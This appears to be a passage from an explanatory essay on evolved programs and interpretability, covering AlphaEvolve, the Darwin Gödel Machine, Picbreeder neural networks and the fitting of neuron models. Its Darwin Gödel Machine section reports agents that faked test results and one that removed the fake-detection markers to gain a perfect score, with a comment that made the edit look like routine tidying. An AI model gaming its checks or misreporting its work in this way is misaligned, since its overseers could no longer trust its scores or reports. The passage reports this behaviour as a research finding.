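Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. This resembles bin packing with two kinds of space, processors and memory. If a machine runs out of memory, its remaining processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve produced this rule for ranking the machines:

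score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The machine with the highest score is preferred. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |
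| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Two such jobs would use up machine B's memory and leave 16 of its processors unusable, so B comes last. The sum m/c + c/m is lowest, at 2, when the two shares are equal, so it penalises this kind of imbalance. The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of room, which puts C ahead of A.

The variable names in the code, "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual", are less helpful than the formula. The variables measure what the job takes, although a residual is normally what remains. Someone who relied on the names might conclude that the rule favours machines the job would nearly fill.

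Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Google DeepMind (2025) says the rule had been in use for more than a year by May 2025.

Engineers can calculate any ranking by hand and see which term caused it, but they cannot tell from the formula why these four equally weighted terms suit Google's mix of jobs. The evidence that they do comes from simulations and measurements after deployment, and a company with different jobs would need to repeat both. The risk is limited because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found capable of running the job.

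### Multiplying matrices, and comments that mislead

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 49 multiplications (7 × 7). AlphaEvolve found a method that uses complex numbers and takes 48. The reduction grows when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which have five levels of blocks, it takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer.

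AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the 48 products by gradient descent, not the products themselves. The changes to this program took 15 mutations. Anyone can verify the products by multiplying them out, even without understanding the program that found them.

Some of the changes have an obvious purpose. The evaluator rounds the program's answers to whole and half numbers, and one change adds a penalty for values that are far from these. Other changes are harder to interpret from their comments. One has the comment "Hallucination loss (encourages exploration by randomly replacing values)". The code does replace some of the candidate's values with random noise, but only after the program has calculated the result that it compares with the correct matrix product. The noise therefore can't affect this main error, only two extra penalties on values that are large or not round. In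 practice, the change exempts a random selection of values from those penalties at each step. This may help, but the comment gives a different impression. Another comment, "Increase scale slightly for better exploration", appears just above code that multiplies the scale by 0.2. This comment may be left over from an earlier version.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve itself by removing parts of it, such as the evolutionary search or the background material in the prompt, and each removal made the results worse. These tests show which parts of AlphaEvolve contributed to its results, but not which lines of the evolved program mattered.

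Mathematicians have learned more from the algorithms that were found than from the program that found them. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a method that avoids complex numbers. It also analyses the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 matrices, and uses them to find an equivalent version with ordinary fractions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the arithmetic besides the 48 multiplications in the 4 × 4 case to 204 operations. AlphaEvolve has also contributed to the theory of multiplying very large matrices, in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026).

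### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and fix software. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. An agent reads records of its performance, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to become parents, but any agent in the archive can.

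After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, so the gains came from the code around it. The gains also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

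The archive records every agent's parent and every change to its code, and the changes are much easier to interpret than the mutations in Avida. The original agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. One descendant gained a command that replaces a single passage and makes no change if the passage appears more than once. Many later agents built on this one. Others began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The winning lineage includes two agents that scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed this path.

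The same kind of record exposed an agent that gamed its score. The language model sometimes wrote imaginary test results instead of running the tests. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for agents that avoided this. Their code added special markers to the record of each real tool use, and the scoring program counted any marker in the model's own text as a fake. The agents could not see the scoring program and were told not to change the markers.

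One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect fakes. The model continued to produce fakes. The comment on the change, "Use structured format instead of text markers", was accurate but made the edit sound like routine tidying. A reviewer would have to know how the scoring worked to see the problem. Another agent, which scored 1.67, had made real progress, for example by deleting imaginary results from the model's text.

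Later systems change more of the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how productive its descendants are, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. Hyperagents, a successor described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Anyone trying to understand the lineage of such a system would have to track changes to that procedure as well as to the agents.

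### Readable code and the four kinds of understanding

Readable code makes it easy to predict a single decision, as the tables above illustrate, but overall performance is harder to predict. Herrmann and Pallez concluded that someone who read the second packing rule could not have known that it would beat best fit.

People are poor at noticing when the names and comments in a program wrongly explain what its parts do. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that specifies what must be true of a function's output. One function returns the numbers that two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct output is [1], but a faulty assertion required [1, 1].

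The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Adding comments did not help overall. Poor comments led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. The functions in this experiment were only a few lines long and had not been evolved. Evolved programs with hundreds of lines are probably harder to judge.

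It is safer to treat a readable program as a hypothesis. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The researchers studied the simplest programs that fitted the data well and treated them as possible explanations of the players' behaviour, still to be tested.

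People can easily edit readable code, but it's often unclear which edits matter. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common edits adjusted numerical constants, while changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The lineages were short, with a median of six steps for mathematical problems and four for programming contests, so a person could read one in full.

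On the mathematical problems, Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their constants, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the best score of the entire run. The later edits to such a program might therefore contain only better constants and no clever idea. Because the tuning was an automatic search, this result doesn't show that a person could have chosen the right values by reading the code.

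Readability helps least with predicting when a program will fail. For the programming contests, the same study rescored programs on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, producing programs that improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. On one problem, two systems both improved on the public tests, but on the private tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

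Some failures come from the fitness function, which a reader of the evolved code may never see. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems who spent months discovering constraints they had not stated and finding scores that led the search to valid solutions.

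## Pictures bred by people, and the same pictures learned by gradient descent

From 2008 until about 2016, visitors to the website Picbreeder ran an evolutionary search with no fitness function. They chose the pictures they liked, and the site bred new ones from them. A small neural network drew each picture, and some of these networks were remarkably orderly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The trained networks reproduced the pictures almost perfectly, but their inner workings were disorganized.

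### How Picbreeder worked

Each screen showed 15 pictures. The user picked one or more as parents, and the site mutated them to produce the next screen, first crossing them if there were several. Users could publish a picture in a gallery, where anyone else could breed from it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) counts 9,758 published pictures with recorded ancestries.

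Nearly all the pictures such networks can draw are shapeless blobs, yet users found thousands of interesting ones, including skulls, butterflies and cars. Users could change their goals along the way, so if the offspring of a picture of an egg looked like a teapot, they could start breeding teapots.

The networks are called compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs). A CPPN calculates the colour of one pixel from its position. The inputs are the pixel's coordinates x and y, which run from −1 to 1, its distance d from the centre, and a constant. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. The program runs the network once for every pixel to draw the picture.

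Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies one of several functions to the total, such as a sine, which produces stripes. Another is a bell-shaped curve, 2e^(−x²) − 1, which produces left-right symmetry because squaring x removes its sign. For example, it gives about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Any later neuron that receives only this value, y and d will also be symmetrical, since its inputs are the same on both sides. A direct connection from x can add small differences between the two sides.

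The site mutated the networks with a version of NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley helped invent. NEAT starts with very small networks, which gradually grow as mutations add connections and neurons. Mutations can also change the weights. The genotype lists the neurons and connections, and each new item gets a permanent number. When two networks cross, the program uses these numbers to line up the parts both inherited from a common ancestor, which makes crossover less haphazard.

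A CPPN has no feedback or memory, so each neuron's activity depends only on the pixel. Running the network on all 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image and shading each pixel by one neuron's activity therefore gives a picture of everything that neuron does at that resolution. A person can lay out the neurons' pictures in order and see how the final image is formed. Beer could not make such complete pictures for the neurons in his circle-catching agent, because their activity also depended on what had happened earlier in the trial.

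### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues studied a network that produces a picture of a skull. Its wiring was irregular, with some connections running from early neurons straight to late ones. When they gave this wiring random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the skull, all three attempts got stuck.

They therefore rebuilt the network in layers, in which every neuron can receive signals from every neuron in the layer before. Connections that the original lacked have a weight of zero, and where a connection skipped several layers, extra neurons pass the value along unchanged. The rebuilt network does exactly the same calculation as the evolved one, but its layout suits gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues then made a second network with the same layers and kinds of neurons but random weights, and trained it on the skull's pixels for 100,000 steps.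 The second network's picture looks identical to the original.

Many neurons in the rebuilt network only repeat a pattern from an earlier layer. Without these repeats, the evolved network has just 24 distinct inner patterns. Left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the later layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has many more distinct patterns, and most are patchworks of fine detail that look little like a skull. The left and right sides do not match until the final output.

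Kumar and colleagues tested what individual weights do by varying one at a time and redrawing the picture, which they call a weight sweep. One weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull in ways that mean nothing to a viewer and almost always breaks its symmetry. The researchers chose published examples that were typical but showed both networks at their best, and they released the complete set.

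A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. The evolved apple network has a weight that swings the stem from side to side without changing the rest of the apple. In the trained copy, weights that change the size of the apple also change the stem. The disorder also appeared when Kumar and colleagues trained standard networks that use only one common function, so it does not come from the unusual mix of functions either.

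Two simple formulas show how identical pictures can come from different designs. Suppose a face has an eye at x = −0.5 and another at x = 0.5. Let bump(z) be a function that is highest at z = 0, has the same value at z and −z, and is zero whenever z is at least 0.5 away from 0. Either of these formulas draws the eyes:

- brightness = bump(|x| − 0.5)
- brightness = bump(x − 0.5) + bump(x + 0.5)

The two formulas give the same result for every x. But if we change 0.5 to 0.6 in the first formula, both eyes move outwards. In the second, each eye has its own 0.5, so changing one of them moves only that eye and makes the face lopsided.

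Kumar and colleagues call an organisation like the first formula's a unified factored representation. It encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. The opposite is a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if it encodes one regularity in several disconnected pieces, like the two eyes in the second formula, and entangled if those pieces also affect unrelated features, as when moving an eye bends the jaw. They hypothesise that networks trained in the usual way towards a specific objective tend to become fractured and entangled.

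The two skull networks draw the same picture, so they are equally predictable, but they differ in how easily a person can say what the parts do and change the result on purpose. Kumar and colleagues argue that this difference also affects learning, because a network that has encoded the symmetry of faces once can reuse it for a new face, while the trained skull network would have to learn each side again.

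### Looking for hidden order

The trained network might have an order that isn't visible in pictures of single neurons. Suppose one neuron carries a + b, where a and b are two features, and another carries a − b. Each neuron looks like a mixture, but adding their activities gives 2a and subtracting them gives 2b. A layer could similarly hold each clean feature as a combination of many neurons. Mathematicians call a choice of such combinations a basis.

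Kumar and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways. They first used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that account for most of the variation in a layer. The resulting pictures were slightly more organised than those of single neurons, but far less organised than the evolved network's. They then changed groups of weights together in random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping a single weight in a randomly chosen basis. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained skull still lost its structure.

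These tests make hidden order unlikely but can't rule it out, because the researchers did not search for the best basis. In the example above, a random combination of the two neurons would usually still be a mixture of a and b.

### Evolving towards a fixed target

Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce fractured entangled representations too, especially when they optimise for a single fixed objective, so it would be wrong to conclude from the skull that evolution produces order and gradient descent produces disorder. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT, without human breeders, to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder pictures. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. The extra size is only weak evidence of disorder, but it suggests that NEAT alone does not explain the order in the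 evolved skull network. Thompson's chip and Beer's agent also evolved for fixed tasks, so on this view they probably have more in common with the trained skull network than with the evolved one.

The people who bred the skull's ancestors were not aiming for a skull. Left-right symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36 of the skull's recorded ancestry. A face with eyes and a mouth came later, followed by the skull, and each could build on the existing symmetry. Gradient descent trained a network to produce the skull directly, without developing the symmetry first.

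Picbreeder also tested how its networks responded to small weight changes, which gradient descent does not do. Every screen showed the user what happened when a parent's weights changed slightly, much like a weight sweep. If all the offspring looked bad, the user had little reason to continue. Lineages were therefore more likely to survive if their mutations had attractive effects, which favours networks whose weights control sensible features. This helps to explain why the evolved networks do so well on weight sweeps. Such networks also seem to have been common on the site. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune that found many of them, so the skull is not an isolated case.

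Picbreeder therefore differed from ordinary training in that its networks were sparse and started small, it had no fixed target, and people chose which pictures to breed. Three studies published in 2026 each changed some of these conditions.

### Training with the evolved wiring

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* whether the sparse wiring could produce the order by itself. They kept the wiring of an evolved network, replaced its weights with random values, and trained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, some of the inner patterns became orderly, and many were symmetrical. But this result was fragile, and training never recovered the original network's organisation. The wiring seems to help, but it isn't sufficient to produce the order.

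They then tried to find a good wiring without copying one from evolution. Their method starts with a fully connected network that can already draw the picture. It compares the neurons' pictures within each layer, and when two are very similar, it removes one of those neurons at random. It then trains the remaining network and repeats the process. For the skull, this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the surviving patterns were clearer and more symmetrical. Three standard methods for thinning a network did not have this effect, even when they left about the same number of weights.

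The researchers also scored each network by the share of its nonzero weights that could be increased by 0.5 while the picture remained recognisable. They changed one weight at a time, redrew the picture, and asked a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge the result. The three standard methods scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. The new method scored at least 0.05 on the skull and 0.07 on the other two, and did better with training algorithms that reached a lower error.

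This is a crude measure of order. A weight that does nothing would pass the test, but Kumar and colleagues were looking for weights with meaningful effects. The published instructions to the vision-language model also ask whether the picture has changed meaningfully, so a "yes" would mean the opposite of what the formula counts. According to Do and colleagues, the scores agree with what they see in the inner patterns, and those patterns are the better evidence.

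The order also depended heavily on the number of layers. The method produced an orderly skull network with 12 layers, but not with 11 or 13. The order also disappeared when one network had to learn the skull, the butterfly and the apple together. The method produced some order for pictures that did not come from Picbreeder, such as a car and a cat, so the effect is not limited to pictures that already had a tidy evolved solution.

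Do and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why orderly solutions are rare. Suppose a picture has P independent parts and a network has L layers of W neurons. An orderly solution gives each part its own neuron, and there are W!/(W − P)! ways to assign them. There are at least about W^(PL) ways to duplicate the parts and scatter them across layers. With three parts and two layers of six neurons, the orderly share is at most 120/46,656, or about 0.0026. Doubling the width to 12 lowers this upper bound to about 0.0004.

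This explains why a larger network has more ways to be untidy, but training does not pick solutions at random. The researchers also argue that almost every solution is orderly when the network is the ideal size, which doesn't fit their own figure of 0.0026 for that case.

### Rewarding regular patterns

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and the fixed target but added a reward for regularity. Two of the four researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull study. Their method trains a second network, the "unified factored organizer" or UFO, alongside the main one. The organizer is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow bottleneck and then tries to reconstruct it. The main network learns to minimise:

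total loss = error on the task + λ × reconstruction error

Here λ sets the strength of the reward. A symmetrical or otherwise regular pattern is easier to compress than an irregular one, so the reward pushes the main network to make its inner patterns regular. The program rescales each neuron's activity before compression, so the main network can't lower the penalty just by making its signals weaker. The organizer also learns only from the parts that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it could adapt to the irregular patterns, which would weaken the pressure on the main network to make them regular.

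Sheppard and colleagues tried two versions on the butterfly. One compressed each neuron's picture to two numbers, and the other compressed a whole layer's activity at a single pixel to four. In the successful runs, the inner patterns were visibly more regular and symmetrical than after ordinary training. The results varied with the random starting weights, and both networks in the published comparison drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The first version also produced many redundant neurons with similar patterns, although a fully unified representation would encode each regularity once. Both versions used the layered form of the network that had evolved to draw the butterfly, so they didn't have to discover a suitable architecture.

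The second test was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 50 × 2 is 100, which is 3 more than 97. There are 9,312 such problems. The researchers trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on half of them and tested it on the other half.

With ordinary training, the network learned the half of the problems it was trained on in under 1,000 steps, but got almost none of the others right for tens of thousands of steps. Then its accuracy on those rose quickly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, makes it happen sooner. The table gives the median number of steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen problems, with the number of successful runs in brackets. An attention link sets how much the network draws on one part of the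 problem when it processes another.

| What the organizer compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 98,000 (8 of 8) | 1,255,000 (8 of 8) |
| One neuron, across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | No median (1 of 8) |
| One attention link, across problems | 8,000 (8 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| A layer's neurons, for one problem | 31,000 (8 of 8) | 66,000 (8 of 8) |
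| A layer's attention links, for one problem | 13,000 (8 of 8) | 16,000 (8 of 8) |

The best version trained about 12 times faster with weight decay and 114 times faster without it, though two of its eight runs without weight decay failed. These figures count steps and leave out the organizer's extra computation. In the versions that compress a whole layer, an organizer with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regularity, also made training two to three times faster, so part of the benefit comes from forcing activity through a bottleneck.

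Ordinary training also produced order in this task, but more slowly. By the time the network with weight decay alone could solve the unseen problems, its neurons had developed highly regular patterns, traces of which were visible much earlier. Gradient descent can evidently find an orderly solution without an evolutionary ancestry or a special reward. There was less need for one with the skull, because the network saw every pixel during training and never had to generalise from some pixels to the rest.

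### AI models as breeders

The order in Picbreeder could come from human taste, since people like symmetry and notice faces. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site with vision-language models in place of the visitors. In each session, a model picked a starting point, bred pictures for 20 generations and published one. It received a brief description of how the site worked but no target. The researchers repeated each 2,000-session experiment six times.

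They compared the results with the human archive on several measures. Recall reflects how well the pictures match 1,824 names of common objects. The two measures of variety reflect how widely the pictures differ in appearance and in subject. Balance reflects how evenly the family tree branches.

| Breeders | Recall | Visual variety | Variety of subject | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
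| One AI model, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| The same model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

With standard settings, the AI's pictures were more recognisable than those from random choices but hardly more varied. The model kept returning to the same pictures and published dozens of slight variations on a single fox or fishbone. People made larger jumps between subjects. One lineage bred by people went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a similar AI lineage reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

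Giving the model 1,000 different personalities brought the scores close to the human ones. However, noisy, uninterpretable patterns made up between 10% and 20% of these archives, and they may have inflated the measured variety because the captioning model described them in many different ways. When the model had only ten personalities, one that was "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay" filled part of an archive with almost identical reddish squares.

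Earle and colleagues did not aim to reproduce the quality of the networks' representations, and they did not test whether the AI-bred networks were orderly inside. Weight sweeps would be a useful next experiment. If the AI-bred networks turned out as orderly as the human-bred ones, human taste could not be essential. If they were less orderly, the cause could be the AI's taste or its habit of breeding from the same few pictures.

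The evidence so far suggests that no single factor is responsible. Sparse wiring helps gradient descent, but only under narrow conditions. A reward for regularity can replace some of what breeding provides, so open-ended search is not the only way to get more regular patterns. Nobody has yet used gradient descent to produce a network that clearly matches the original skull network in both its inner patterns and its weight sweeps.

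### Large trained networks

A network that draws one skull is a very small-scale model of a system trained on much of the internet. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data could lead a network to learn a regularity and encode it once, though they suspect this happens less for subjects with little data. Networks that draw pictures are also relatively easy for people to interpret, because we already have names for the parts of a face and can recognise a weight that opens the mouth. A language model might organise its knowledge well, but in ways nobody has names for.

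Kumar and colleagues argue that large models are fractured too, mostly because their behaviour is inconsistent. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had separate methods for adding different things. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but it could still be fractured, as is the network trained to draw the skull, which reproduces the picture perfectly. If good behaviour is compatible with the hypothesis, then only evidence from inside the models can count strongly against it.

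*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. Early researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that responded to edges in images or kept track of quotation marks in text. Later work traced circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together. By 2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. A known problem is that the list can change when the autoencoder starts from a different random seed.

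Barez and colleagues conclude that understanding of the models still lags behind what they can do. Researchers often attribute part of the difficulty to single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. Kumar and colleagues think this mixing probably results from fractured, entangled circuitry.

Sheppard and colleagues credit Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) with the suggestion that networks may be easier to understand than researchers originally thought. But a network that is easy to read can still be fractured, because every neuron could have a clear job while many of them duplicate parts of the same regularity.

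A network trained on the board game Othello illustrates the difference. It learned to track the board from lists of moves alone, using many local rules. One rule applies only when the last move was to square A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. That rule is easy to read, but the network lacks the single general rule that a human player would use.

Sheppard and colleagues also think that interpretability research mostly describes representations without asking whether those representations are good. If researchers assume that a capable network must be well organised inside, they will blame their tools when they cannot make sense of it. The tools may be at fault, but the network may also be a jumble of special cases.

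The evidence from language models is mixed. Researchers have found simple geometric structures for counting, colours and the days of the week, which suggests that the models represent these subjects in an orderly way. But GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 18.3% lower on instruction following when researchers reworded prompts without changing their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may be orderly on subjects with plenty of training data and fractured on those with little. Nobody can yet measure fracture inside a large model well enough to test this.

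## Evolving model neurons to match recordings

Neuroscientists use evolutionary algorithms to estimate unmeasured values in models of real nerve cells. A modeller writes down the equations, and the algorithm searches for values that make the model's behaviour match recordings of the cell. The resulting models can match the cell's behaviour closely. But very different values often match it about equally well, so a good fit does not show that the model works the way the cell does.

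### A conductance-based model

A nerve cell has a voltage across its membrane and signals with brief jumps in this voltage, called spikes. Ions cross the membrane through channels, which are proteins that open and close. Each type of channel mainly lets through one kind of ion, such as sodium or potassium. A conductance-based model treats the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, in parallel with one variable conductance for each type of channel:

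C dV/dt = I − Σᵢ gᵢ aᵢ (V − Eᵢ)

- V is the voltage, and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge it takes to change the voltage by one unit.
- I is the current that the experimenter injects.
- gᵢ is the maximal conductance of channel type i, which sets how much current would flow if all those channels were open. It depends on how many of them the membrane has.
- aᵢ is the fraction that are open, which changes with the voltage.
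- Eᵢ is the reversal potential, the voltage at which no net current flows through those channels.

Suppose the maximal sodium conductance is 100 millisiemens per square centimetre, 1% of the channels are open, the voltage is −40 millivolts and the reversal potential is +50 millivolts. The sodium term is 100 × 0.01 × (−90), or −90. With a typical capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, this current alone would raise the voltage by 90 millivolts per millisecond. The rise opens more sodium channels, which produces the spike. Potassium channels open later and have a reversal potential of about −85 millivolts, so they bring the voltage back down. To model a branching cell, researchers divide it into compartments, each with its own voltage, and add the currents that flow between neighbours.

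The maximal conductances are the hardest values to measure. Experimenters isolate one type of channel by blocking others with drugs. Many of these drugs never wash out completely, so experimenters measure different conductances in different cells (Saska and Nowotny, 2016, *Methods for building accurate models of individual neurons*). Channel density can also vary from one branch of a cell to another. Modellers usually leave the maximal conductances as free parameters, and for decades they adjusted them by hand.

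### One error for each feature

Scoring a model by comparing its voltage with the recorded voltage at every moment has two problems. A real cell responds slightly differently each time it receives the same current, so any single recording is an arbitrary target. The score would also give little weight to the height of a spike, because the peak is so brief.

Schuermann and Druckmann (2007), in *Report on the generic rules for constructing compartmental dendritic models*, present an alternative that they developed with four colleagues. Their targets were two inhibitory cells from rat cortex: an "accommodating" cell, whose firing slows down during a steady current, and a "fast-spiking" cell, whose firing hardly slows. For each cell they took 15 recordings, five at each of three current strengths, and extracted six features. These were the spike rate, the degree of slowing, the delay before the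 first spike, the height and width of the spikes, and the depth of the dip between them. Each feature has its own error:

error = |model's value − average recorded value| / standard deviation of the recorded values

If the cell fires seven spikes on average with a standard deviation of one, a model that fires eight has an error of 1. A model can therefore miss by more, for the same error, on features that vary more in the cell itself.

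Adding up the errors would require a decision about how much a late first spike matters compared with a wrong spike rate. A multi-objective algorithm postpones this decision. It says that one candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. Suppose the recordings give 10 ± 2 spikes per second, a height of 30 ± 2 millivolts and a delay of 50 ± 5 milliseconds:

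| Candidate | Rate | Height | Delay | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 30 | 60 | 1, 0, 2 |
| B | 10 | 34 | 55 | 0, 2, 1 |
| C | 14 | 32 | 60 | 2, 1, 2 |

A dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the better height and B has the better rate and delay. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form a Pareto front, like the one symbolic regression uses to trade accuracy against length.

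The search began with 300 random candidates, each with 12 parameters: the maximal conductances of ten channel types and two leak conductances. The program simulated every candidate at all three current strengths and averaged each feature's error over them. It then chose parents by dominance, with a penalty for candidates with many close neighbours, which kept the population varied. Children took values from both parents, and mutations became smaller as the run went on. A run of 1,000 generations took less than a day on 112 processors.

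On average, the best models were off by about one standard deviation per feature, but they got the height of the first spike noticeably wrong. Druckmann's team had also shifted the opening voltages of two types of channel by 10 and 20 millivolts, because the published values did not produce the right spikes.

Some models in the final population matched one feature of the recordings better but another worse. One model of the accommodating cell fired 14 spikes in two seconds, exactly the recorded average, but its firing slowed down too little. Another slowed down more realistically but fired 13 spikes. A modeller has to choose between them according to what the model is for.

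### From single cells to large collections

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in detail, turned this approach into free software, which Van Geit, Gevaert and colleagues (2016) describe in *BluePyOpt*. Their main example is a model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, with 20 free parameters and 35 target features, including the size of a spike after it travels 660 and 800 micrometres up the cell's main dendrite. The search ran for 200 generations of 100 candidates and took a couple of hours on 50 processor cores.

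Gouwens, Berg and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle used a genetic algorithm to build models of 170 individual neurons from the mouse visual cortex (*Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types*, 2018). They based each model on the shape and recordings of a single cell, then tested the model with additional stimuli. These models had active channels only in the cell body. *Structure and function of axo-axonic inhibition* describes models from the same database that have channels throughout the cell and require 43 fitted values each.

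Other models represent a type of cell instead of an individual cell. *A universal workflow for creation, validation, and generalization of detailed neuronal models* (2023) averages each feature over many cells of one electrical type, evolves a model to match the averages, and transfers it to many different cell shapes. *A multiscale electro-metabolic model of a rat neocortical circuit* (2025) uses BluePyOpt to fit models of eleven electrical types for a single circuit.

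### Different parameters, similar behaviour

Here are three of the models that Schuermann and Druckmann published for the same accommodating cell. The values are maximal conductances in mS/cm².

| Channel | Lowest total error | Best spike rate | More realistic slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sodium | 359 | 305 | 389 |
| Slow potassium | 242 | 277 | 175 |
| Fast potassium | 423 | 38 | 29 |
| A-type potassium | 99 | 19 | 122 |
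| Kv3.1 potassium | 218 | 6 | 42 |

The Kv3.1 conductance is 36 times as large in one model as in another. Some of this variation is due to degeneracy, meaning that a change in one conductance can compensate for a change in another. The scoring also contributes. If the score depended only on the number of spikes, any model with the right number would score perfectly, even if the spikes were oddly spaced.

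An evolved population is a poor guide to how common such alternatives are, because its members descend from one another. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, avoided this problem by choosing a grid of parameter values in advance and simulating every combination, instead of evolving models.

They studied the pyloric rhythm, in which a small group of neurons in the stomach nervous system of crabs and lobsters fires in a fixed order. Their model had three neurons and seven synapses (connections between neurons). They used five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, which gives 150 combinations. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths and the other three had six, from 0 (no connection) to 100 nanosiemens, which gives 5⁴ × 6³, or 135,000 combinations. Together these make 20,250,000 circuits, which took several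 months to simulate.

| Requirement | Circuits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| The neurons fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| 15 features of the rhythm also match recordings from 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

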